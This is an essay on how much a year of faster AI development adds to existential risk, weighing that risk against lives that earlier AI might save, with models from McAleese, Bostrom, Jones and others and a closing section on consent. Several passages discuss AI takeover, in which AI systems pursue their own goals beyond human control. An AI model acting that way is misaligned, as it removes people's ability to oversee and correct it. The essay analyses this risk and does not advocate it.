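The estimate also depends on the other inputs. Without diminishing returns, she would bring AI forward by 105 minutes and the added risk would double. If someone else would have done 90% of her work, the added risk would fall to a tenth of the original estimate. A pessimist who assumes a slope of 5 and no diminishing returns would estimate 82,000 expected deaths, a thousand times more than the 82 estimated by an optimist who assumes a slope of 0.1 and 90% replaceability. Neither set of assumptions is absurd.

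### Where a slope of one point comes from

McAleese proposed a slope of about 1 percentage point per year in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), an essay from the time of GPT-3. He first estimated the risk of catastrophe if somebody had built superintelligence that year. With no alignment work, he thought the probability might be 90% or higher. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk from AI over the whole century at about 10%, assuming serious efforts to reduce it. McAleese chose 50%, between the two. He then guessed that each year of alignment research would remove about one point, which amounts to guessing that the problem would take about 50 years to solve.

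Stating the guess both ways makes it easier to criticise but gives no evidence for it. Starting from the same risk, someone who expected a solution in ten years would get a slope of 5 points, and someone who expected one in 500 years would get 0.1 points.

McAleese also assumed that the risk falls in a straight line, though he knew that it might not. Diminishing returns would make the slope steep early on and flatter later. But more people may join the field, and their work becomes more relevant as they learn what kind of system will turn out to be dangerous. He guessed that these effects roughly cancel, and added that even uneven progress has an average rate. That is true, but an average over 50 years is a poor guide for someone who speeds up AI in 2026. She needs to know how much researchers would have learned in the particular weeks or minutes that she takes away.

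McAleese weighed the gain from waiting against the dangers that accumulate in the meantime. He used Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as the world remains vulnerable (such as asteroids and nuclear war), and step risks, which come with a single transition such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Using Ord's figures, he estimated the total state risk at about 0.003% a year. His estimate of the risk reduction from a year of alignment research is about 300 times larger, so it would still exceed the state risk even if it were ten or even a hundred times too high.

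### Comparing fast paths with slow ones

Forecasters can also estimate the slope by comparing the risk on a fast path with the risk on a slow one. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT, did something like this in November 2026. In lectures that the podcast host Wiblin republished, he put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that no one, including a president, could stop them. He hopes the probability is much lower because he doesn't expect developers to go as fast as they could, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic government responses.

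In his September *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he estimated the overall risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. By November, in a podcast interview excerpted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, he said the risk over the coming year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead without slowing down to take precautions.

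The 15% and the coin flip are estimates of different things, so the 35-point gap between them is not the risk added by haste. The 15% covers only three years and includes the possibility that no AI capable of a takeover appears in that time. The coin flip describes one way of developing AI and has no matching deadline. The fast path is also the careless one, so some of the difference comes from missing precautions and would remain if careless developers took longer. To turn Christiano's view into a slope, we would need to know how much lower the risk is on the cautious path and how much longer that path takes. If the risk were 20 points lower and the path took four years longer, the slope would be 5 points a year, but Christiano supplied neither number.

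He also revises his estimates quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he raised his estimate of the probability of sustained acceleration in AI from 50% to about two thirds within two months, while warning that he had little confidence in the data. One reason was a test of freelance jobs that take a person around ten hours. AI systems had completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and now completed about 40%. This is good evidence that AI is improving fast, but it doesn't show how much safer an extra year would make people.

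Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes an effort. In his intermediate scenarios, the American government might secure one to three years for safety work, or a leading company might use a lead of two to nine months. Dividing the 68-point difference between the extremes by ten years gives 6.8 percentage points a year. That probably overstates the effect of time alone, because the safest scenario also has far more political support and far more people working on the problem.

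A mathematical model from October 2026 implies a much steeper slope. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works with cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the danger over the whole period of development. The probability of catastrophe follows from it:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

At full speed H is 1.386, which gives a probability of 75%. A 12-month pause at the start lowers H to 0.511 and the probability to 40%. The pause does only as much good as 7.48 months at the initial rate, because each month's learning reduces a hazard that earlier months have already made smaller. Even so, it lowers the probability by 35 percentage points. With that slope, the researcher in the example would be responsible for about 287,000 expected deaths.

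However, the model assumes the 40%. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), explains that the productivity of safety research is set by a judgement about what a 12-month pause would achieve, and everything else follows from that. The model can therefore show what people should do if a year helps that much, but not that it does. The companion paper also notes that the 75% applies only to a rapid takeoff at full speed, whereas surveys of researchers report medians of 5% to 10% overall. If the risk at full speed were 10% and a pause cut the hazard by the same proportion, the year would remove about 6 percentage points.

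A person's estimate of the total risk provides a rough check on their slope. Someone who puts the total risk at 4% cannot also believe that a year's delay would remove 5 percentage points. Someone with Christiano's view of the fast path could consistently choose a much larger slope, but may still choose a small one if they expect developers to waste the extra time.

### When a delay adds risk

Speeding up AI could also reduce total risk. McAleese noted that engineered pandemics and other dangerous future technologies are step risks too, and that Ord's estimates for them add up to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence that arrived before those technologies might protect people from them. On McAleese's figures, a speed-up would reduce total risk if each year without superintelligence added more than about one percentage point of other risk. Spread evenly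 over a century, 8% is only 0.08 points a year. Nearly all of that risk would have to fall within about eight years to reach one point a year.

He also worried that delay would create a hardware overhang, a stock of cheap and powerful chips that builds up before anyone uses them for superintelligence. If chips keep improving while developers wait, more organisations will be able to afford a dangerous system later, and some of them will be careless. Slowing chip production as well would avoid this but require even more coordination.

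Waiting can also be dangerous because of the AI that already exists. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a pause in which researchers learn nothing only lengthens everyone's exposure to that danger. Christiano has a related concern about companies slowing down only after they have a very powerful model. He thinks there is a good chance that someone will steal the model during the delay, because security at the frontier companies is too weak. He concludes that they should slow down now and improve their security first.

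*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) shows that a small change in one assumption can reverse the sign of the slope. It defines the slope much as the formula above does, but measures cumulative hazard per month instead of percentage points per year. The slope becomes negative, meaning that faster AI reduces risk, if a 12-month pause would leave the probability of catastrophe above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the hazard at full speed builds up with time regardless of progress. The companion models assume that the pause would leave the probability at 40%, about nine points below the first threshold, and nobody can test that judgement.

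In the same model, the slope first rises and then falls as safety research becomes more productive. An extra month does little to reduce the risk if researchers learn almost nothing in that time, or if they learn so quickly that they will have solved most of the problem anyway. Speeding up adds the most risk when alignment is hard but researchers are making progress. Someone who thinks alignment is hopeless and someone who thinks it is easy may therefore both choose a slope near zero, even though they disagree completely about the total risk.

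### Counting in microdooms

Some people who give advice on careers in AI safety count in microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so the researcher in the example adds exactly one. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the unit for people whose work reduces risk. It offers three models of what a safety worker achieves, all of which assume that the total risk from AI is above 20%:

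- If growth from 350 safety workers to 10,000 lowered the risk by 10 points in a straight line, each additional career would avert 10 microdooms.
- If growth to an ideal workforce of 100,000 lowered it by 20 points with diminishing returns, the next career would avert 49.
- If the existing 350 workers already lower it by 10 points, and a tenth of them have 90% of the impact, the average worker averts 286 and the worker in the middle of the ranking averts 31.

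Each result comes mostly from dividing an assumed reduction in risk by the number of workers. If the whole field has lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 10, the last model gives 2.86 microdooms for the average worker.

In that model, safety workers vary widely in their effect, with a mean of 286 and a median of 31. If capabilities researchers vary as much, the average of one microdoom describes few of them. The median researcher would add about a ninth of a microdoom, or some 900 expected deaths, and a small number of exceptional people would add many times the average. Someone deciding whether to take a job should then consider carefully which group she belongs to.

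The unit also lets people compare acts without agreeing on how much the future is worth. One commenter on the post supposed that 10^36 people might live in the Milky Way, and calculated that each second of a typical safety researcher's work would be worth about 10^22 future lives. The commenter did not believe this result and gave reasons to expect a much lower one, including that most research has little influence and that somebody else often makes the same discovery later. People who reject the 10^36 estimate can still discuss whether the researcher averts 31 microdooms or 3.

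### The objection from false precision

A figure such as 8,200 looks far more exact than the guesses behind it. Critics of these calculations say they are too speculative to guide anyone's actions. No data establish the slope, reasonable people disagree about its sign, and a person who already wants the job can choose inputs that make the risk look negligible. Numbers also gain authority as people repeat them. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 post, used 0.75% as one of its inputs. Its writer later admitted not knowing where that figure had come from, and thought other numbers were probably wrong too. A commenter on the post wrote that making the effect of such work positive is harder than making it large.

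Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more general version of the objection in 2011, and a commenter on the microdoom post brought it up. He argued that people should not take estimates of expected value literally, even when the estimates are unbiased. If someone roughly calculates that one career is worth a thousand times as much as another, a big error is a more likely explanation than a real thousandfold difference, so she should move only part of the way from her earlier belief toward that result. She should move less when the evidence behind the calculation is weaker.

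The usual reply is that people who act without an estimate are still implicitly assuming one. A researcher who takes the job because the risk is "too speculative" behaves as she would if she had estimated it at zero, and zero is one of the least plausible values. If she is unsure whether the speed-up raises or lowers the risk, her average estimate still isn't zero unless the possibilities happen to cancel. For example, if she gives a 60% chance to a slope of 1 point and a 40% chance to a slope of −1, her average is 0.2 points, which still means 1,640 expected deaths. Christiano says that any figure for the risk of takeover is a subjective opinion, but he publishes his own to show roughly how big he thinks the problem is.

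This reply is right about zero, but it doesn't justify the figure of 8,200. An extreme guess can also dominate an average. A researcher who gives even a 10% chance to the 35-point slope adds 3.5 points to the average from that possibility alone, more than three times the slope in the example. The 35-point slope rests on an assumption about what a pause would achieve, and Karnofsky's advice applies most strongly to inputs like that.

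The formula is more dependable when someone uses it backwards. A researcher can decide how many expected deaths she would accept for the good she hopes to do, and then work out which slope would change her mind. If her limit is 82, the critical slope is 0.01 points a year. She then has to judge only whether the true slope is below 0.01, not whether it is 1 or 5. McAleese's comparison of alignment research with state risks works for the same reason, since the gap is 300 times and large errors wouldn't change the conclusion, although an error about the sign would.

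Comparing two speed-ups doesn't even require knowing the slope. Suppose a new training method brings AI forward by a day, and the researcher's year of work brings it forward by 53 minutes. If nobody else would have done either, and both acts affect the same period and equally careful developers, publishing the method changes the risk about 27 times as much as her year of work does.

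## Can the benefits of having AI sooner outweigh the added risk?

Speeding up AI could save lives on balance even if it makes catastrophe slightly more likely, because people are dying of conditions that better AI might cure. This is the accelerationists' strongest moral argument. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If a superintelligence could prevent those deaths, developing it a year sooner would save about 62 million lives.

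Bostrom thinks comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette is misleading, because people are already dying without it. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with serious heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, but the disease could kill the patient in the meantime. This argument doesn't depend on physics or on indifference to human survival, so people who fear AI have to answer it too.

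### The break-even point

Suppose that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrives, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that only people now alive count. A year's delay then costs 62 million lives. If the delay also lowers the probability of catastrophe by some amount Δ, it saves Δ × 8.2 billion lives on average. The gain equals the loss when

Δ = 62 million / 8.2 billion = 0.76%

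On these assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.76 percentage points. Speeding up therefore does more harm than good if the slope in the formula for added risk is above about 0.76 points per year.

This overstates the loss from waiting, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If P is the probability of catastrophe without the delay, the threshold is roughly 0.76 × (1 − P) points, which is 0.61 points if P is 20% and 0.38 points if P is 50%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain would expect to lose almost nothing by waiting. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, where they say that lives would be lost to delay if superintelligence didn't kill "exactly the same people."

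The threshold also depends on what AI would do for people and on whose lives count. The figures below assume that P is small.

| If AI goes well, it would... | Who counts | Break-even slope (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| prevent every death | People now alive | 0.76 |
| prevent half of all deaths | People now alive | 0.38 |
| prevent a tenth of all deaths | People now alive | 0.08 |
| give each person ten extra years | People now alive | 0.15 |
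| let people live 1,400 years on average | People now alive | 0.69 |
| make life twice as good, but no longer | People now alive | 1.25 |
| prevent every death | People now alive and ten future generations of the same size | 0.07 |
| begin a civilisation that lasts a billion years | Everyone who would ever live | 0.0000001 |

Counting the people who would die before AI brings better medicine exaggerates the harm of delay. Someone who dies a year before the cures arrive loses only the ten extra years those cures would have given them. A catastrophe would take about 50 years from the average person, the 40 they can already expect plus the ten from better medicine.

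Much longer lives raise the threshold again, but not above 0.76, because a catastrophe would destroy the same long lives that a delay puts at risk. With an average lifespan of 1,400 years, the threshold is 0.69, because people would still sometimes die in accidents.

Better lives can raise the threshold further. If AI doubled the quality of everyone's life without lengthening it, a person with 40 years left would have a future worth 80 present-day years. A year's delay would lose them one of those 80, or 1.25%. An accelerationist who cares mainly about reducing poverty can therefore have a stronger case for haste than one who cares mainly about preventing death.

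Even with superintelligence, doctors would have to test new treatments and companies would have to manufacture them. If this always took ten years, delaying AI by a year would still delay the cures by a year. The delay would do less harm only if people would find some of the cures without superintelligence in the meantime.

### The researcher's 53 minutes

The researcher in the earlier example brings AI forward by 53 minutes, or 0.0001 year. If AI would prevent every death, having it that much sooner would save about 6,200 people. With a slope of 1 point per year, she also causes 8,200 expected deaths by making catastrophe more likely, so her year of work causes 2,000 more expected deaths than it prevents. With a slope of 0.1, she causes 820 expected deaths, and the benefit is more than seven times the harm.

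Replaceability doesn't change whether her work does more good than harm. If someone else would have done 90% of it, she saves 620 people and causes 820 expected deaths. Both numbers shrink by the same proportion, so she can judge which is larger without knowing how productive she is.

But the two numbers describe very different prospects. If AI goes well and ends death, some 6,200 people live because of her. The 8,200 expected deaths come from a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies. Simply adding them means treating them as comparable, but someone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcome could refuse the job even with a slope below 0.76.

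### Bostrom's model for people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, and he restricts it to those alive today. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year, they would have about 1,400. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy if

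(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If medicine advanced less and people could expect only 60 years, the limit would be 33%. If those years were also twice as good, it would rise to 67%.

The 97% figure is the level of risk at which average life expectancy is the same with and without superintelligence, not a level that Bostrom recommends. A person might reasonably refuse a 4% chance of living for centuries if it came with a 96% chance of immediate death. People can also delay superintelligence without giving it up forever. Someone who would accept a 30% risk if the only alternative were no superintelligence should still wait a year if waiting cuts the risk to 25%.

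Most of the paper is therefore about when to launch. In the basic version, each year of safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk. At 10% a year, for example, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times as the best for people now alive:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
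|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

As in the earlier model of a pause, extra time is most useful when the problem is hard but researchers are making steady progress.

Many of the waits are short partly because Bostrom assumes that people face the same chance of dying every year until superintelligence arrives. To give them 40 more years on average, he has to set that chance at 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. The actual death rate is 0.76% a year, because most people alive today are too young to be at much risk of dying soon. The model therefore overstates deaths in the first years of waiting by a factor of more than three.

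With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is eight months. Using the actual death rate in the same formula gives about 11 years, or closer to ten after allowing for the ageing of people now alive. His method is sound, but with realistic mortality it supports a much longer wait than his own figures do.

People who care less about the distant future have less reason to gamble for a very long life. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. Most waits shorten again if we assume that life after superintelligence is twice as good.

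Bostrom also considers a version in which researchers learn fastest once the system is built. He supposes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after that, at 25% a year for the following year, and slowly thereafter. If the system would normally take five years to build and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then wait 1.3 years before deploying it.

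This gives accelerationists a reason to speed up capabilities work even if they take the risk seriously. But the advantage depends on the pause at the end. A researcher who speeds up the work can't control whether her employer later waits 1.3 years. If it doesn't, she has brought the danger forward without gaining the safety work that was supposed to follow. Bostrom notes that it is unclear which company is ahead and that any lead is a few months, which leaves a company little time to pause alone.

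Testing could work better than waiting for a fixed time. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people don't know the initial risk and can run imperfect tests before deciding when to launch. They wait 3.2 years on average instead of 1.3, and launch at an average risk of 17.3% instead of 20.2%. They benefit only if they are willing to keep waiting after bad results.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old and seriously ill people might not survive a long wait, and people whose lives are miserable have less to lose. Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, would therefore favour an earlier launch. He rejects the contrary view that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer. That view favours waiting, since a catastrophe would deprive young people of years the old have already had.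 Bostrom replies that much of what makes extra years unattractive in old age is illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

Age doesn't determine people's opinions, however. Häggström writes in *full speed ahead* that he is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he reaches 65. He finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. A calculation of each person's own life expectancy also leaves out people's concern for their children and the world they leave behind. Bostrom accepts that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

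### How much risk would economic growth justify?

Economists have weighed the same choice in terms of income. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks what chance of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his main example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When someone's consumption doubles, one more dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3. With γ at 1, Jones finds that large gains in consumption could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2 or 3, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less.

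The fall is so steep because a γ above 1 limits how good consumption can make a life. Somebody who already lives comfortably is near that limit, so no amount of money could compensate them for a serious chance of losing everything. This holds even in Jones's singularity scenarios, where growth becomes explosive.

Jones finds that if AI also cut death rates in half, even a society with γ at 3 would accept a risk of about 25%. People with comfortable incomes gain little from being able to buy more, but a great deal from living longer. For someone who cares only about surviving, a death from cancer is as bad as a death from AI, so they may accept some risk from AI to reduce their risk of dying from cancer. Jones gets this result even when he doesn't discount the future at all.

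The true value of γ is uncertain. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a blog post, puts people's measured γ at around 1.5, between the value at which Jones would accept a great deal of risk and the value at which he would accept very little. But γ matters much less once the calculation includes longer lives. The economic case for taking a large risk therefore depends mainly on medical advances rather than greater wealth.

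Like Bostrom's 97%, these percentages are limits on the risk of a gamble that society takes only once, and they don't show that society should take it this year.

### When future people count

People often quote *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) in favour of speed, although its main conclusion is the opposite. The paper estimates how many potential lives are lost if humanity settles other stars later than it could have. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each of them, every second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If advanced computers could also run conscious minds, the figure would be about 10^29.

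Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could delay technology only by years or decades. If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the possible value, while an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

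The last figure in the table of break-even slopes comes from this view. The threshold is more than seven million times lower than the one for people now alive, so any realistic reduction in risk justifies waiting. Someone who holds this view would tell the researcher to refuse the job unless she is extremely confident that speeding up AI adds no risk.

Bostrom examined a different moral view in each paper, so the 2026 paper doesn't show that he had changed his mind. In 2003 he already noted that someone concerned only with existing people should care about speed, because those people must survive long enough to benefit. In 2026 he worked out what follows from that view and left the interests of future generations for later work.

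A person can take a position between the two views, caring about future generations without thinking that trillions of possible people in distant galaxies should outweigh everyone alive. If ten more generations the size of today's count equally and lose little from a year's delay, the threshold falls to 0.07 points. The researcher's work would then be harmful on a slope of 0.1, without any assumption about other galaxies.

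### Barnett's objections to the long-term case

Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, objects to using the distant future as a reason to delay AI. He argues that nobody can know how a delay would affect the world thousands or millions of years from now. The effects on people alive today are much easier to foresee, since they would get new medicines later and some would die waiting. He concludes that decisions about AI should depend mainly on how they would affect people alive today.

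His argument works well against detailed predictions about distant civilisations, but extinction is unlike most long-term effects. The effects of an ordinary law usually fade or become impossible to trace, but extinction is permanent. If a delay makes human extinction less likely, it makes human life more likely in every later century, and knowing this doesn't require predicting the politics of those centuries. It is uncertain whether a delay does make extinction less likely, but people who care only about the present face the same uncertainty.

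Barnett also argues that an AI takeover, unlike an asteroid that destroyed all complex life, might leave behind a thriving civilisation of machines. If those machines were conscious and lived well, a strict utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, should value their lives as much as human ones. Barnett therefore thinks the usual case for delay depends on an unspoken preference for the human species, much like a preference for one's own nation, which means it isn't strictly utilitarian.

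He allows that someone could make a utilitarian case for delay by arguing that machines wouldn't be conscious, or that misaligned AI would create enormous suffering. But he says that supporters of delay rarely make such arguments or offer evidence for them. He also agrees that human extinction would be terrible for the people who died in it. But if their deaths are the reason to avoid extinction, the deaths of people who miss the cures count in the same way, and the threshold is again 0.76.

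One reply is that human civilisation has an advantage over machines because people know that they are conscious and that they care about things such as friendship and happiness. A misaligned AI would by definition pursue something its makers didn't intend, and most goals it might pursue don't require happy minds. Barnett answers that an AI civilisation could just as easily turn out better than a human one, so people should suspend judgement.

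Suspending judgement doesn't remove the problem, however. If an AI civilisation would on average be worth 99% as much as a human one, a takeover would lose only 1% of the future's value. But with a billion years at stake, the break-even slope would still be only 0.00001 percentage points a year. The utilitarian case for delay disappears only if the machines' future would on average be at least as good as the human one, and Barnett has no more evidence for that than his opponents have against it.

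Others accept the label and say they value humanity's survival for its own sake, even if that isn't utilitarian. Barnett's argument doesn't refute them, because it only shows that they can't present their view as one that every utilitarian must share. Most people aren't utilitarians, so this may be a small concession.

### Could faster growth shorten the dangerous period?

Even someone who cares greatly about the distant future might favour speed if it led humanity out of danger sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develop this argument mathematically in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They start by assuming that the danger at any moment depends only on the current level of technology. For example, a society that can engineer viruses but can't stop them faces a high risk every year until it learns how.

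Cumulative risk, X, works like the cumulative hazard H in the earlier model of a pause but covers all future time, so the probability of survival is e^(−X). Suppose humanity must pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year. If this takes 40 years, X is 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is about 18%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage takes 20 years, X is 0.1 and the chance is less than 10%. Faster progress might bring a more dangerous year forward and alarm everyone who lives through it, but it still lowers the cumulative risk.

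In this model, catastrophe would eventually be certain if technology stopped advancing for good, because the yearly risk would stay at its present level, however small. Faster progress helps only if later technology becomes safe enough, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why faster growth might make a society safer in the long run. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more for safety. Danger can therefore rise while a society is poor and fall as it becomes rich, as pollution has sometimes done. If governments respond well, faster growth makes a society rich and cautious sooner. Expecting a better future also gives people a reason to take more care now.

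The argument fails if safety depends on the calendar. In an example that Trammell and Aschenbrenner give themselves, technology makes the world more dangerous while protective policies and tools improve at a fixed pace:

danger at time t = (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2)

A larger k means faster technological growth. If k is 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If k is 1.5, protection never catches up, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Supporters of pacing fear something similar, because elections, treaties and some alignment research can't move as fast as AI.

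The argument is also about speeding up all technology equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their basic result doesn't cover speeding up AI without speeding up vaccines, verification or alignment research.

Another difficulty is that the danger may come from the development itself, as in their example of creating an AI with unknown and immediate effects. If each experiment has the same chance of disaster whenever it happens, doing it sooner doesn't change the total risk. Speeding up can add risk if running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence, although a richer society's precautions may offset this. The model therefore gives a good reason not to halt technology permanently, but a weak reason to train the next frontier AI system a month early.

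### What people would accept for a year

In an online discussion, a supporter of slowing AI down said he would accept about 0.1 percentage points of extra existential risk to avoid a year's delay, assuming governments were already working hard to control AI. He accepted this much partly because other disasters could happen during a long delay. He thought there was about a 1% chance each year of a shock that would leave less capable people in charge of AI. Ignoring such dangers, he would accept only 0.002 points.

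Another participant called 0.1 points very aggressive and doubted that any government would knowingly take such a risk to get AI a year sooner. He suggested 0.01 instead. The first participant replied that governments already tolerate large risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce at some cost.

A supporter of acceleration thought the common-sense figure was closer to 1 point. He argued that societies spend vast sums on health care and very little on preventing extinction, that governments run up debts, and that many people have few children, all of which suggests that people care more about their own lives than about distant generations. The reply was that societies also spend little on research into ageing itself, and that most people would rather protect children than help the old live to 130. An American in their thirties has about a 0.25% chance of dying each year, and halving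 that to allow for people's concern for children gives roughly 0.1 points.

Spending is weak evidence for any of these figures. People rarely get to choose between a medicine and a lower chance of extinction, and many have never thought about it. Government debt may reflect poor institutions more than anyone's considered view of the future.

The participants also disagreed about how much delay would reduce the risk, and this probably matters more. The supporter of a slowdown thought that a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk. If the risk started at 20%, a five-year pause would remove ten points, or two points a year, which is well above even the threshold of 0.76 points a year. The supporter of acceleration doubted that any delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount. People with such different estimates would disagree about a pause even if they agreed on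 how much a life is worth.

### Getting the benefits without superintelligence

The argument for haste assumes that the cures depend on superintelligence, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares reject. They point to gene therapies and cancer vaccines that researchers are already developing, and to narrow AI, which is built for a particular task such as designing drugs and could speed up this work without matching human abilities in general. If ordinary research and narrow AI would prevent half of the deaths that superintelligence could prevent, and just as soon, delaying superintelligence by a year would cause 31 million deaths instead of 62 million, and the break-even slope would fall to 0.38.

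Accelerationists can reply that ageing may be too complicated for narrow tools, and that general systems are improving quickly because they can combine knowledge from many fields. Nobody knows how much of medicine needs superintelligence, but the answer directly affects how much harm a delay would do. An estimate that credits AI with preventing every death should therefore account for the deaths that people could prevent without it.

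Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because most people now alive could expect to live that long. Critics of his paper complain that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though he models the pace of safety research in great detail.

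Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend preserving the brains of people who die, so that later medicine might revive them. If this worked, waiting would do much less harm, but nobody has ever revived a preserved person, and a dying patient can't count on it. Their case for narrow AI is stronger because it doesn't depend on such an unproven possibility. A rule could limit the training of more powerful general models but leave scientists free to use existing ones and to build specialised tools for medicine. This would preserve at least some of the benefits that accelerationists fear losing.

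## May AI developers impose this risk on people who have not agreed to it?

In Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, the patient decides whether to have the operation, but nobody has asked the 8.2 billion people who would die in an AI catastrophe whether they accept the risk. A speed-up that on average saves more lives than it ends might still wrong them, just as a surgeon wrongs a conscious patient by operating against her will, however good the odds.

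If imposing any risk on others required their consent, people would block one another's plans until society came to a halt, as the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. For example, anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident dies, so each resident could forbid everyone else to drive.

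The opposite answer is that only expected results count, but this permits too much. Suppose an official must expose either one person to a 90% chance of death or a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so the official would have to choose the first option, though many people would think it fairer to spread the danger. This view also gives consent no weight of its own. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that utilitarians see no moral difference between risking your own life for some gain and risking somebody else's. A developer who estimated that the slope was just below the break-even point could therefore go ahead even if everyone on Earth objected.

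Most writers on the subject look for a position in between. In *Risk and Rights*, for example, Steigleder (2012) wants principles that respect both the people at risk and the people whose plans endanger them.

### Paying for the right to endanger people

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who defended a minimal state, asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why people shouldn't be free to do anything to one another as long as they pay for the damage. One of his reasons is fear. A man who hears that somebody slipped, broke an arm and won $2,000 in court may think the victim lucky. But if a stranger says he may break the man's arm next month, and will pay $2,000 if he does, the man will spend the month afraid. Other people will be afraid too, and those who aren't injured will get no compensation for their fear.

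Another of his reasons is that a payment that only makes up for the injury leaves the victim no better off, so the person who caused it keeps the whole gain. A victim who could have refused might have negotiated a share of that gain.

Nozick doesn't want to forbid every risk that lacks consent, because finding and bargaining with everyone affected may be impossible or hugely expensive. He sets out three possible rules for a risky act:

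1. Forbid it, even if it turns out to hurt nobody.
2. Allow it if the agent compensates the people it actually harms.
3. Allow it if the agent compensates everyone it puts at risk, harmed or not.

Compensating only the people harmed works reasonably well for driving, where insurance covers most of the damage, and for many nuclear plant accidents. It fails for an existential catastrophe, which might leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

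Developers could in principle pay everyone at risk, since they would pay before any harm occurred. Suppose each person would accept $1, an invented price, for a one-in-a-million chance of death. The researcher in the earlier example, whose year of work adds that much risk, would owe $8.2 billion. A company that added one percentage point of risk would owe $82 trillion, and probably more, because few people would accept a large risk at the same rate as a tiny one.

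Accelerationists can reply that AI itself would compensate people for the risk, through cures and cheaper goods. That compensation might be generous, but the companies alone would set its terms, and people would receive most of it only if AI development turned out well.

Nozick also considers whether the public owes anything to the people it stops from taking risks. He has some sympathy for an epileptic who may not drive and has to pay for taxis, though he might never have hurt anyone. He then considers a manufacturer who wants to use an efficient process that is very risky but harmless if things go well. When he asks whether the neighbours must make up the manufacturer's losses if they prevent it, he answers, "Surely not." AI companies resemble the manufacturer much more than the epileptic.

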